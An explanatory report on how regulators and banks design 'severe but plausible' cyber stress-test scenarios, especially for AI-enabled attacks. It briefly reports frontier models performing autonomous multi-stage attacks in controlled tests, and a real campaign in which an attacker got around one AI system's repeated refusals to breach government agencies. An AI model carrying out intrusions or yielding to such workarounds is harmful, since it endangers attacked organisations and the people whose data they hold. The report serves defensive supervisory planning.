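# Designing severe but plausible scenarios for AI-enabled cyberattack stress tests

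## What a severe but plausible scenario is

A stress test is an exercise in which a bank, or the public authority that supervises it, works out what would happen if something went badly wrong. The best-known tests estimate how much money a bank would lose in a deep recession. More recently, supervisors have begun to run cyber stress tests, in which firms work out how they would respond to and recover from a hypothetical cyber disruption, and what harm would follow. Both kinds of test begin with a scenario, a description of an imagined event. The scenario is usually expected to be "severe but plausible", meaning bad enough to strain the firm or the financial system and credible enough to be worth preparing for.

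A scenario is usually credible because something similar has happened before. A financial crash scenario can draw on 2008, but cyberattacks carried out largely by AI systems have almost no track record. Even so, someone now has to write a scenario for one. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, plans to include a scenario involving frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) in its 2027 test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

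### Four kinds of test

Financial firms go through several exercises that people easily confuse, and a scenario does a different job in each.

In a capital stress test, the harm is financial loss, and the test checks whether a bank has enough capital to absorb it. In 2025 the Bank of England tested seven large lenders against a hypothetical slump in which UK output fell by 5% and house prices by 28%. All seven passed, according to Newsio's *Bank of England warns of heightened risks but trims banks reserve requirements* (2025). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) concluded that UK banks could keep supporting the economy even if conditions were materially worse than expected.

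A cyber stress test models a disrupted service instead of an economic slump. In its 2022 test, the Bank of England asked firms that provide or use a UK retail payments scheme to model a loss of data integrity, meaning that they could no longer trust their records. Holding plenty of capital does not solve that problem. One finding, summarised on the page for the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, was that firms need both back-up ways of making payments and ways to reduce harm, such as giving customers credit. In the 2024 test, which covered wholesale services, participants supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. Taking part is voluntary, and the Bank describes the test as exploratory.

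In a threat-led penetration test, authorised testers imitate real attackers and attack a firm's live systems. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is updating CBEST, the UK version, to reflect what attackers can now do. Such a test can show whether an intruder would get in, but it is less suited to working out what happens to households and other banks if payments then stop.

In a simulation exercise, people from many organisations practise making decisions as an imagined incident unfolds. In October 2026 the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, through which UK financial firms and authorities work together, ran one called SIMEX26 about disruption to a global cloud computing provider. The same event can be used in both an exercise and a stress test. The Bank of England aligned its 2026 cyber stress test, also about a cloud provider, with SIMEX26, but the stress test runs throughout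 the year and its findings will be published in summer 2027.

Plausibility matters more in stress tests than in penetration tests or simulations. Penetration testers largely show whether an attack is plausible by getting in or failing to, and participants in a simulation can learn to coordinate even if the premise is a little far-fetched. A stress test's conclusions rest mainly on its scenario, and if acting on them is expensive, the people who have to pay have a reason to call the scenario unrealistic.

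### Where the phrase comes from

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, a body of banking supervisors that sets international standards, reviewed banks' stress testing. Its *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) notes that a stress test is "commonly described" as an evaluation of a bank's financial position under a severe but plausible scenario, so the phrase was already in circulation when it became official language. The Committee did not define either adjective, and much of its review describes how badly banks had applied both.

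Before the financial crisis, the scenarios that banks called "severe" were too mild. They typically produced estimated losses of no more than a quarter's earnings, and usually much less. Banks often copied a past market upheaval, but past upheavals had been shorter than the crisis and gave no information about the new mortgage products at its centre. Risk managers also found it hard to win support for harsher scenarios, because boards and senior managers often regarded extreme or innovative ones as implausible and could refuse them on that ground.

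The Committee gave no number. It called estimating the probability of stress events in advance "problematic", because the statistical relationships behind such estimates tend to break down under stress, and it wanted more weight on expert judgement. It also recommended reverse stress tests, which start from an unacceptable outcome, such as insolvency, and work back to its possible causes. Before the crisis, most senior managers had seen little value in these tests because the outcome seemed so remote. Starting from the outcome fixes the severity, which leaves less room to negotiate a milder scenario.

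Otherwise, the Committee relied on procedure. Banks should document why they chose their scenarios and how much the results depend on the scenarios' severity, and supervisors should challenge scenarios that look too mild. This is a sensible substitute for a definition, but it works only if supervisors have some idea of what would be severe enough.

The Basel Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) replaced the 2009 text without clearly defining "severe but plausible". Under the current version, *Stress testing* (2026), scenarios should be "sufficiently severe but plausible". What counts as sufficient depends on the objective, and the scenario must provide a meaningful test of banks' resilience. The key terms section defines an adverse scenario as a set of conditions significantly more negative than a baseline, "reflecting severe but plausible conditions", but does not explain that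 phrase.

The Committee keeps its principles general so that they fit different banks and countries and still apply when practice changes. A fixed figure for a fall in house prices, for example, would suit some economies and be absurd in others. But with principles this general, two competent people can disagree about whether a scenario is plausible, and the text does not settle the question.

Under the Basel Committee's current principles, scenarios without a basis in historical events may be warranted if new or heightened vulnerabilities appear or if the historical data contain no severe crisis. The lack of a precedent is therefore not enough reason to reject an AI scenario. However, the Committee does not explain there how to distinguish credible unprecedented events from those that are not credible.

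### From losses to services

The phrase then moved from banks' losses to their services. UK regulators published a discussion paper in 2018, consulted on proposals in December 2019 and issued final policy in 2021. According to *Impact Tolerances* (2021), a guide from The Investment Association, the trade body for UK investment managers, the regulators introduced impact tolerances in the 2018 paper.

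An important business service, such as making payments, is one whose failure could harm customers, the firm or the financial system. An impact tolerance is the maximum acceptable disruption to that service, usually stated as a length of time. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, expects firms to set a tolerance for each important business service.

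*Operational resilience*, a joint document from the Bank of England and other UK authorities, proposed that firms stay within their tolerances during "severe (or in the case of FMIs, extreme) but plausible scenarios". FMIs are financial market infrastructures, the payment systems and clearing houses on which other firms depend. "Extreme" presumably demands more than "severe", but the wording does not indicate how much more.

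The Basel Committee (2021) uses a similar idea, tolerance for disruption, in its principles for operational resilience. The consolidated text published by the Bank for International Settlements defines it as the disruption a bank is willing to accept "given a range of severe but plausible scenarios". A UK firm sets its tolerance and then tests itself against scenarios, whereas the Basel definition makes the scenarios part of the tolerance itself. A bank that interprets "severe" too mildly could therefore set a tolerance that means little.

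The BIS text also directs a bank to "assume that disruptions will occur". Before 2008 a board could dismiss a scenario because the event seemed unlikely. If everyone has to assume that some disruption will come, the dispute shifts to what it would look like, including how long it would last, how many firms it would reach at once, and whether the data would survive. That is a more useful argument to have when the threat is new, but somebody still has to explain why an outage of one length is credible and a much longer one is not.

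### Attacks run by AI

Cyberattacks differ in their details but tend to pass through the same broad stages. The attacker first gains entry, either at the target or at a supplier it relies on, then spreads to other systems, looking for the ones that matter. The final stage is the effect, which may be stolen data, corrupted records or a service that stops. The time between entry and spread has shrunk. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike that put the average for criminal attacks at 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than in the previous year. Penetration testers work through entry and spread, but a cyber stress test can begin at the effect, as the Bank's did in 2022 when it gave firms a loss of data integrity to deal with. The scenario can therefore leave much of the attack unspecified, but its designers still have to establish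 whether an attack could cause that much damage.

An autonomous multi-stage attack is one in which an AI system carries out a chain of linked steps with little or no human direction. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has seen this in controlled conditions. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England reported the results and judged that frontier AI "may move the bar" for severe but plausible scenarios. The latest models could attack vulnerable systems in several stages, work that would take skilled professionals days. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would fare against a well-guarded bank.

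The models that count as "frontier" also change quickly. The Bank's July report used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as its examples, and by September Crisanto and colleagues were describing successors to both. A scenario based on what the best model can do at the time of writing may be out of date before any firm has run it.

People usually judge whether an event is plausible by its base rate, meaning how often that kind of event has happened in the past. There are hardly any autonomous attacks to count, and it is unclear which attacks qualify. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker breached nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data relating to up to 195 million people. Two commercial AI systems did much of the technical work, but a human directed the campaign, several of the agencies were breached by manual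 methods, and one of the AI systems repeatedly resisted requests until the attacker found ways around it. This case would count as an AI-assisted attack but probably not as an autonomous one. Crisanto and colleagues also describe an attack that comes closer to being autonomous, in which the AI system needed human input at only a few key moments.

Existing records do not help much with the sorting. Investigators commonly classify attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Anthropic, whose analysis Crisanto and colleagues draw on, found that the catalogue covers individual techniques but does not yet capture an AI system running a whole operation or choosing targets. An analyst could therefore review many incidents coded this way and still not know how many an AI had run.

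Even a clean count of past attacks would soon be out of date. A base rate is a useful guide while conditions stay roughly the same. Crisanto and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether the newest models will change the pattern of attacks. They expect that to depend on how widely the capabilities spread, how well safeguards hold and whether defenders can patch faster than attackers exploit. Any of these could change within months. The short record of autonomous attacks is therefore weak evidence, both for the claim that they are unlikely and for any particular estimate of how likely they are.

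### Who writes the scenario

Because there is so little history to constrain a scenario, it matters more who writes it. Firms write scenarios for themselves, and the Basel Committee wants banks to go beyond the ones supervisors prescribe and tailor their own to their businesses and weak points. A bank uses the results to plan its capital and funding and to inform its board's appetite for risk. Under the operational resilience rules, it also uses them to check whether each important business service would stay within its impact tolerance. Firms know their own systems better than outsiders do, but they also have the most to gain from a mild scenario, and the years before 2008 are a reason to take that risk seriously.

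Industry groups write scenarios so that firms can rehearse together. A bank can work out alone what it would do if its cloud provider failed, but it can only guess what its competitors would be doing at the same time. A joint simulation like the one in October lets banks find out.

When supervisors give every bank the same scenario, they can compare the results and see where several firms across the system depend on the same thing. Because a common scenario is not tailored to any one bank, the Basel Committee told supervisors in 2009 to make clear that their scenarios were no substitute for a bank's own. Supervisors also write scenarios to test their own responses. Business Quarter reports that an exercise scheduled for December 2026 will examine how financial authorities would coordinate during simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI.

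A supervisor's scenario can also lead to a change in the standard it tests. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the whole financial system, revised its own impact tolerance for payments and settlement based on the 2022 cyber stress test.

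## How supervisors have built cyber stress tests

The 2022 test behind this revision also made the Bank of England one of the first authorities to publish findings from a cyber stress test, and few others have done so since. *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (Baudino, 2026) compares recent tests by the Bank, the European Central Bank (ECB) and Denmark's financial supervisor. Some authorities examine the financial system as a whole, with each firm providing part of the information, while others examine firms one at a time. This choice determines much of the test's design, including which firms take part, whether participation is voluntary, and how the authority writes the scenario. In all three tests, though, the scenario starts after the firms' defences have failed.

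### Payments, settlement and the cloud

In its 2022 cyber stress test, the Bank of England wanted to learn how quickly firms could identify the kind of disruption they faced. It also wanted to learn how financial stability would be affected if corrupted data made firms miss the Financial Policy Committee's impact tolerance for payments, which is that payments should go through by the end of the day they are due. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023), a letter to firms from two of the Bank's executive directors, describes the scenario. An attacker, helped by an insider, simultaneously changes payee details at two firms to redirect payments. The firms detect and confirm the attack outside business hours.

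The Bank invited both systemic and smaller firms to take part. Those that accepted worked through the scenario as a desktop exercise, without touching live systems, and then shared their findings with supervisors. They could adapt the scenario to their own business and technology as long as it stayed equally severe. Because cyber stress testing was new, the Financial Policy Committee decided against a formal pass or fail.

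Breeden and Mackinnon said that the scenario was hypothetical and that the Bank had not drawn on threat intelligence or known weaknesses in the payment system. FStech's *UK banks to face tougher BoE 'cyber stress test'* reported that the committee's choice of a data integrity problem built on work the industry had already done. Firms that had helped to identify the problem would have found it hard to dismiss as fanciful. The industry's work is weak evidence that such an attack was likely, but the Bank did not present it as evidence of that. It wanted a problem that would exercise firms' response and recovery.

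Breeden and Mackinnon later told firms that, by March 2025, they had to be able to stay within their impact tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. They gave the 2022 scenario as an example, although it was not based on threat intelligence.

Many of the findings concerned problems that no bank could solve alone. If several firms reroute payments at once, the fallback system may not have enough capacity, so Breeden and Mackinnon urged firms to test rerouting at scale. They also wanted the industry to agree in advance who could make decisions when its committees were too slow, particularly at night or on weekends. To recover from corrupted data, banks would need clean records to compare with their own, and the payment infrastructures would probably have to supply those.

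The test also exposed a problem with the payments tolerance. Completing payments by the end of the day could do more damage than delaying them, and a bank might be unable to restore its service while an infrastructure it relied on was still down. The Financial Policy Committee's revised tolerance allows for both situations.

For the 2024 test, the Bank moved to wholesale services, which financial institutions provide to one another. *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025) describes a disruption to settlement, the step at which cash and securities change hands. Participants worked through a suspected cyberattack, a confirmed one and a longer one, all of which damaged the integrity of the settlement data. Universal and specialist banks took part, while insurers and building societies modelled the disruption from the position of customers. According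 to Baudino, the Bank used one central scenario to model the financial effects and explored the variations through less detailed questions, so firms did not have to repeat the whole exercise.

Firms are more likely to cut their connections to an affected firm or infrastructure once an attack is confirmed than while it is only suspected. Disconnecting can stop the attack from spreading, but it also stops transactions, including any that staff had hoped to process by hand. Participants acknowledged that getting outside assurance that it was safe to reconnect could take longer than both their own impact tolerances and the Financial Policy Committee's.

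Mackinnon and Benjamin reported that participants were good at modelling scenarios and had mature plans for response and recovery, but that most did not properly understand the committee's tolerance or how their own decisions could destabilise the system. Some chose to process nothing during the disruption because they feared that partial processing would make the records harder to reconcile, or thought that prioritising some customers' payments would break the Financial Conduct Authority's rules on treating customers fairly. The authority replied that rigidly processing payments in order of arrival was more likely to break those rules. Participants might never have raised this objection if the Bank had given them a less awkward scenario.

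Customers whose trades had not settled would also lack cash they had counted on, and some might sell assets quickly, spreading the trouble to other markets. The banks providing the service could lend to them, but did not know enough about the customers' funding to be sure of meeting demand in a long incident.

The Bank published some of its test materials with the findings, including a toolkit for tracing harm through the financial system and a list of "severity amplifiers" that firms can use to make a scenario harder or easier. A disruption is worse if it lasts longer, happens near the end of the trading day, affects more firms or data sets, or coincides with volatile markets. Press coverage, unrelated news and a botched first response can also make it worse. The list includes no guidance on when a scenario becomes too severe. Mackinnon and Benjamin added that it may be necessary to assume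 that some controls, such as the first backup, fail so that the test produces valuable results. They justified this by what firms would learn, and gave no figure for how often backups fail.

In July 2025 the Financial Policy Committee approved three objectives for future tests, which the Bank of England renamed Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Tests. The tests should:

- provide strategic insight into the sector's vulnerabilities and their effects on financial stability;
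- test how well firms and the sector can respond to and recover from disruption, and limit its effects on financial stability;
- help firms to mature their approach to operational resilience and financial stability, including their role as managers of systemic risk.

None of these objectives requires the Bank to estimate how probable a scenario is. The Bank will invite all systemic firms in rotation and will bring in organisations it does not regulate as observers and advisers. It also plans to look beyond payments and settlement.

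The 2026 test, launched in April, involves a cloud and third-party disruption aligned with SIMEX26. *Stress Test of Operational Resilience* (2026), from Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, explains why this alignment might be useful. In a standard crisis exercise, which lasts about a day, a game master gives participants new problems that they must react to quickly. The stress is realistic, but there is little time to examine how people reached their decisions. A stress test lasts much longer, so participants can try an approach, think about it and change it. Running both on one scenario should let the Bank compare firms' first reactions with their considered ones.

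### The European Central Bank's test

The ECB directly supervises the euro area's most significant banks, and EU law requires it to stress test them at least once a year. In 2024 it used the annual test to examine cyber resilience. These banks had reported a surge in cyber incidents, which the ECB attributed partly to geopolitical tension and the digitalisation of banking. The ECB (2024) tested 109 banks, nearly all of those it directly supervises, and tested 28 of them more extensively.

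All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents for supervisors to analyse. The 28, which the ECB picked to cover different business models and countries, also had to recover actual IT systems, show evidence that the recovery had worked and receive supervisors on site. The recovery exercise is notable because a questionnaire mostly shows what a bank expects to be able to do. Baudino warns that firms may report, almost by default, that they would meet their own recovery time targets, and argues that authorities should be able to challenge such answers.

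In the ECB's scenario, every preventive measure had failed and a cyberattack had severely affected the databases of each bank's core systems. This would be extreme as a forecast, but the ECB wanted to test how banks would respond and recover. If a bank could have argued that its defences would hold, it would have had nothing to recover from. Baudino notes that penetration tests cover the defences.

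Supervisors also have a practical reason to start the scenario from the damage. Banks run different technology, so a supervisor could hardly write one detailed attack that made sense at 109 of them, but each bank can apply the same damage to its own systems. The lessons carry over to disruptions without an attacker, such as a power cut or a faulty software update.

The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery frameworks in place but that areas for improvement remained. The published findings do not show how many banks recovered quickly or how long the slowest took. The ECB fed the results into its annual review of each bank, with no automatic consequences for capital requirements or supervisory scores.

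There is better evidence of what banks did afterwards. *Disciplining digital risk* (2026), by Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, uses confidential ECB data to identify "laggard" banks, which had been spending too little on cybersecurity for the risks they faced, and compares how spending changed in different groups of banks around the time of the test. Spending rose by 45% on average across the sector, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026), and the laggards increased theirs the most. The average is weak evidence for the test's influence, since banks had other reasons to spend more as attacks increased. The larger rise among laggards is more persuasive, though some of them might have caught up anyway. Banks still seem to have responded to scrutiny, even though the test had no pass mark.

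### Denmark's two tests

Denmark's Financial Supervisory Authority ran its first cyber stress test in 2023, with four banks and three of the data centres that serve the country's banks. It chose them because they were essential to Denmark's financial infrastructure. In the scenario, as Baudino describes it, customers first see wrong amounts entering and leaving their accounts, and nobody knows why. The banks have to find the cause, correct the errors and decide whether to keep operating. Then an attack hits an outside supplier of critical IT, which needs about a week to produce a fix. Key functions at the banks are unavailable for at least seven days, and the supervisor did not allow the banks to assume that they could restore the systems themselves.

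That last rule was important because, without it, a capable bank could have assumed a quick recovery and learned little. The supervisor's published lessons included that firms should make conservative assumptions about recovery time, and that a test needs a long enough horizon because the damage builds up gradually. Each participant also received its own supervisory follow-up report, but the authority treated the exercise as a chance to learn and took no action against anyone.

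In 2025 the supervisor and Danmarks Nationalbank ran a second test, this time to see how the sector would cope together. The participants were six banks, four IT providers and VP Securities, which provides infrastructure for the securities market. The authorities chose securities trading because many other activities depend on it. In the scenario, an attacker gradually alters trading data over several weeks before anyone notices, so the backups may be corrupt too. Danmarks Nationalbank calls the scenario "extreme yet plausible".

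Technical and business staff from the participating firms helped write the scenario. They met in workshops to propose and rank possible events, then helped prepare data sets that simulated the corruption. During the test, participants prepared individually on paper, handled the critical moments together in real time, and then worked out how to recover the data and reopen the market. The organisers adjusted the timeline during the test in response to participants' reactions.

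The two authorities could defend the scenario as realistic because the people who ran the systems had checked it. The firms were judging a scenario they would face themselves, but they had little reason to soften it because the test had no pass mark. The scenario was harsher in one respect than a typical contingency plan, which assumes that the rest of the sector is working normally.

Participants found it hard to manage their own crisis while contributing to the sector's joint response. Recovery depended on contributions from every firm, but firms were ready to reopen at different times. Reopening early would limit the economic damage but risk trading on unreliable data. The sector has since begun work on a joint playbook for a breakdown in securities trading and on better coordination of what firms tell the public. Danmarks Nationalbank cautions that how the authorities designed and organised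 the test affected what participants learned.

Other central banks have disclosed less. Baudino reports that the central banks of Portugal and Slovenia built on the ECB's test and added an analysis of their domestic financial systems, and that the Reserve Bank of Australia ran a cyberattack exercise on the country's high-value payments system.

### Following an incident through the system

The Danish authorities put firms in the same exercise and so saw them affect one another. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, has published a series of reports since 2020 on how authorities can study such effects more systematically.

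An authority first has to choose between two ways of covering cyber risk, which the ESRB distinguished in its 2022 report. It can include an attack in an ordinary financial stress test, for example as the trigger for a shortage of cash, and measure the losses. Or it can test operations separately, as the authorities in the UK, the euro area and Denmark did. Losses are easier to add up across banks than operational results, but Baudino notes that attempts to measure them have produced only modest figures. A test that counted only losses could therefore make a serious disruption look minor.

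The authority then writes a scenario, and the 2022 report includes hypothetical examples. After that it has to trace how the disruption would spread. The ESRB identified three channels in its 2020 report, which the ECB has since used in its own proposals for system-wide cyber stress tests:

- The operational channel carries the disruption itself, as when one bank's payment system fails and other banks cannot complete their transactions.
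- The financial channel carries shortages of cash and losses.
- The confidence channel carries fear, as when customers or other banks withdraw because they no longer trust a firm to recover.

The channels can reinforce one another. A bank that stops receiving payments may run short of cash, and rumours about the shortage may then do more harm than the original fault.

To trace how a disruption spreads, the ECB sees a role for top-down tests, in which the authority models the whole system itself, alongside bottom-up tests, in which firms report how they would be affected. Baudino describes a top-down simulation by Kotidis and Schreft in which an attack reduces some firms' ability to process payments, so other banks receive less money than they expected. Those banks may then hold too few reserves to send their own payments, and the disruption reaches firms that the attacker never touched. Such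 a model can cover far more firms than a workshop can, but its results depend on the size of the first shock the modeller assumes, which firms' own answers can help to estimate.

### Scenarios taken from real attackers

CBEST, the UK's threat-led penetration testing scheme, bases its tests on what attackers are known to do. When the Bank of England announced it, IT Pro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response* reported that the Bank had gathered intelligence on criminals, terrorists and "rogue states" and planned to test 20 major institutions. The Bank's *2024 CBEST thematic*, published in the scheme's tenth year, describes CBEST's purpose as helping firms identify, understand and fix their vulnerabilities. The same year, UK authorities introduced STAR-FS, a companion scheme that makes this kind of testing available to a wider range of firms.

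TIBER-EU, the European counterpart, sets out how authorities, firms, threat intelligence providers and the testers who play the attacker should work together on a controlled attack. Countries adapt it, and in Denmark the authority responsible is the central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank. The bank reports that Nordic Financial CERT, a cybersecurity body for the region's financial sector, produces an annual threat report with the involvement of test participants.

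Threat intelligence gives these scenarios support that the stress tests lack. If a bank's board doubts that anyone would attack in a certain way, the testers can point to a group that already has, and then show whether the attack works on the bank's own systems. The support is weaker for attacks that nobody has yet carried out or that investigators do not yet understand, so even an updated CBEST will need some basis for going beyond the known cases.

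In the latest findings, the *2025 CBEST thematic* (Bank of England), regulators described "gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses", as American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reported. Some firms had left systems unpatched or poorly configured, given staff more access than they needed, or stored passwords in plain text. Testers could still trick employees into revealing passwords and access codes. The regulators warned that "tactical fixes alone are insufficient", because quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place. In November 2026, *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reported that regulators were advising banks and insurers to adopt board-level responsibility for cybersecurity.

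Through CBEST, the authorities keep finding basic gaps at the country's most important firms, which makes it easier to accept a stress-test scenario in which every preventive measure has failed. But the findings mostly concern the early part of an attack. They do not show that an intruder could corrupt a bank's core databases or alter trading data unnoticed for weeks, which is the part of the scenario that strains firms most.

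US regulators rely more on tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through a crisis. American Banker points out that these exercises do not necessarily involve breaking into live systems, and that the lack of equivalent US tests makes it hard to say which country's banks are better protected.

### What the choices gain and lose

| Test | Attack specified or assumed | Firms hit in the scenario | Pass mark or exploration | What the public learned of the scenario |
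|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2022 | Specified in outline, success assumed | Two directly, others through payments | Exploration | Theme before, outline after |
| Bank of England, 2024 | Suspected, confirmed or prolonged, success assumed | Many | Exploration | Outline with the findings |
| Bank of England, 2026 | Cloud and third-party disruption assumed | Many | Exploration | Theme while the test runs |
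| ECB, 2024 | Assumed | Each bank on its own | No pass mark, but results feed the annual review | Brief outline |
| Denmark, 2023 | Specified in two stages, success assumed | Mainly each firm on its own | Learning, with individual reports | Outline after |
| Denmark, 2025 | Specified, success assumed | Many, acting together | Learning, with some individual reports | Outline after (participants helped to write it) |
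| CBEST and TIBER-EU | Carried out by testers | One | Weaknesses for the firm to fix | Common findings only (CBEST) |

By assuming that the attack has succeeded, an authority avoids arguing about whether it would have and avoids publishing anything useful to criminals. But some details of the attack still affect recovery. A bank that does not know how long the intruder was inside cannot tell which backups to trust, so the Danish authorities specified several weeks of gradual data corruption. Once success is assumed, the scenario's plausibility depends on the damage rather than the break-in. The published accounts explain why their scenarios were useful much more fully than they explain why the damage would be that bad and no worse.

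The ECB treated each bank as the only victim, which let it test 109 banks and compare them. Supervisors can then spot a bank that expects to take far longer to recover than its peers, or one whose answers look too optimistic. But each bank may count on help from competitors, suppliers and infrastructures that would be in trouble themselves in a wider attack. System-wide tests expose that mistake, but they take more coordination and usually involve few firms. To keep them manageable, authorities often limit the scenario to one market. Baudino observes that this makes the effects easier to quantify but probably understates them, since a real incident could spread to other markets.

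No authority in the table set a pass mark for its stress test. There is no single number, like a capital ratio, that would show whether a bank had recovered well enough. Without a pass mark, firms may also speak more frankly, and more of them may volunteer. According to Baudino, the Bank of England has had no trouble finding volunteers. A pass mark would probably also revive the old dispute over plausibility. But a test without one doesn't guarantee that firms will fix the problems they find. The Bank leaves much of the follow-up to the industry. The ECB has more leverage because its results feed into supervision, and the spending by laggard banks suggests that this leverage works.

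Authorities publish little about their scenarios, mainly to avoid exposing participants' weaknesses. With only a line or two about what happened and for how long, outsiders can hardly judge whether a scenario was severe enough, or whether an authority has chosen a similar level of severity from one test to the next. Firms that did not take part can still use a general account, and the Bank's published materials let them run versions of the 2024 test. Showing participants a draft beforehand, as the Danish authorities in effect did in 2025, helps to catch details that make no sense for a particular firm. It also removes the surprise, but that matters less in a test that lasts for months than in a one-day exercise.

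## How firms choose scenarios for their own tests

Supervisors test a limited number of firms, and only occasionally. Otherwise, firms test themselves with scenarios they write. UK banks must do this under the operational resilience rules, whose transition period ended on 31 March 2025. The scenarios a bank picks partly determine how much it must do to comply.

### What the rules require

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) explains what it expects of banks and insurers in supervisory statement SS1/21. Firms also answer to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how they treat customers and covers these tests in a section of its handbook, *SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing* (2022).

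Neither regulator gives a measure of "severe but plausible" there, but the PRA explains why the limit matters. It accepts that it would be disproportionate to hold firms to their tolerances in circumstances that are "beyond severe or implausible", a point The Investment Association (2024) passed on to its members. A bank has to work on a weakness that would make it miss its tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario, but not one that would do so only in an implausible scenario.

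The PRA does not want firms to spend much time on the relative probability of incidents, because an impact tolerance already assumes that a disruption has happened. A bank can therefore test itself against an autonomous AI attack without first estimating how often such attacks will occur. It still has to separate rare events from implausible ones, and SS1/21 contains no method for doing so.

In SS1/21, the PRA also accepts that a firm may miss its tolerance because of rapid technological change, since building resilience takes time. This could matter more as AI improves. A bank could reasonably use it to explain a gap that a new AI model had just opened, but it would be a poor excuse for a gap that had existed for years. In either case, the PRA expects a plan and a timetable for closing the gap.

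The FCA is more specific about range. Firms must identify adverse circumstances "of varying nature, severity and duration" that are relevant to their business and risk profile. Its guidance then gives five kinds of scenario to consider:

- corruption, deletion or manipulation of critical data;
- loss of facilities or key people;
- loss of critical services from third parties;
- disruption to other market participants;
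- loss or reduction of the underlying technology.

All five describe what the firm loses without specifying the cause. An attack run by AI could produce several of these losses, so a firm can test for much of the damage without writing a scenario about AI. But a firm that has tested data corruption once, with plenty of time to notice it, might think that test also covers a faster version.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how financial firms manage technology risk, and technical standards set out the detail. Under the European Commission's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (2024), firms must test "an adequate set of severe but plausible scenarios" and design the tests to challenge the assumptions behind their continuity plans. Where relevant, they must also consider the failure or insolvency of a technology supplier and political risks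 in the supplier's country. This kind of political risk has a precedent from June 2026, when a US export control directive led Anthropic to disable two of its newest models for all foreign users for almost three weeks, as Crisanto and colleagues recount. A European bank that relied on one of those models would have lost access to it without a cyberattack.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) also lists scenarios for firms to take into account as a starting point. Firms should judge how relevant and plausible each one is, decide whether they need others, and focus on those where investment in resilience would be most effective. That focus makes sense for a firm with a limited budget, but it could also lead the firm to give a serious scenario lower priority because preparing for it would be expensive.

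*CPS 230* (2023), a standard from Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, requires firms to keep critical operations within tolerance levels "through severe disruptions". Canada's Guideline E-21 and the Basel Committee's 2021 principles also use severe but plausible scenarios. An international bank can therefore use similar language everywhere, but it cannot tell from that language whether a scenario that satisfies one supervisor is severe enough for another.

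The authorities differ more on how often firms should test. The PRA asks for regular testing without fixing an interval, and expects firms that change their operations often to test more frequently. The FCA also wants regular tests, and requires one after a material change to the business and another after the firm makes improvements in response to an earlier test. Under DORA, firms must test all systems that support critical or important functions, and must do so at least yearly, according to the FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial supervisor.

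The FCA's triggers concern changes inside the firm, so a new AI model that makes attacks easier would not by itself trigger a test. The PRA comes closer to covering this case, since it wants testing plans to consider how a firm's environment is changing and whether this creates different vulnerabilities.

### From a map to a scenario

Together, the UK rules and guidance amount to a procedure that starts with mapping each important business service. The firm identifies the people, processes, technology, facilities and information the service needs. In the PRA's example of trade execution, if the risk management team has to clear a trade before anyone can execute it, the clearance process belongs on the map, although customers never see it. The map must also cover what suppliers provide, and firms should understand where those suppliers depend on suppliers of their own.

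The firm then considers what would happen if parts of the map became unavailable or unreliable. The PRA wants tests of both cases, because a service that keeps running on bad data does not count as within its tolerance. A bank that tested only outages would miss the kind of problem that the Bank of England and the Danish authorities chose for their exercises.

Firms can take ideas for scenarios from previous incidents and near misses, both their own and other firms'. The PRA suggests looking across other sectors and countries too. In March 2026, the FCA named the previous year's outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare, along with the cyberattacks on Jaguar, M&S and the Co-op, as severe but plausible scenarios that firms should consider. Although a carmaker and two retailers differ from a bank in most respects, their experience shows what a cyberattack can do to a large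 company, which a bank needs to know to test its recovery.

A firm can find real cases in other sectors of the damage it wants to test, even if people rather than AI systems caused it, but it cannot learn from them whether an AI system would cause the damage faster or at more firms at once.

Next, the firm varies the severity. Under SS1/21 it can do this by removing more resources, or different ones, or by making a resource unavailable for longer. In observations published before the 2025 deadline, the FCA said effective testing plans increase both the resources lost and the length of the outage in steps, so that the firm learns the point at which it can no longer stay within its tolerance. As with a reverse stress test, the firm doesn't have to decide in advance how severe the scenario should be.

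The PRA also expects firms to include scenarios in which they anticipate exceeding their tolerances. Boards then have to judge whether that failure is acceptable and explain their reasoning to supervisors. These tests make plausibility easier to judge. Before a test, directors can only debate whether an imagined attack sounds realistic, but afterwards they know what combination of losses would stop the service and can ask whether it could happen.

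Firms can run these tests on paper, as simulations or on live systems. By 2024 the FCA wanted them to rely less on desk-based judgement and more on evidence, including penetration tests, simulations, trials of switching to back-up systems, and lessons from real incidents. The PRA also says a test should not pose a material risk of disruption, which limits what a bank can try on its live payment systems. For the harshest scenarios, firms will probably have to combine practical trials of individual parts with a paper analysis of the whole.

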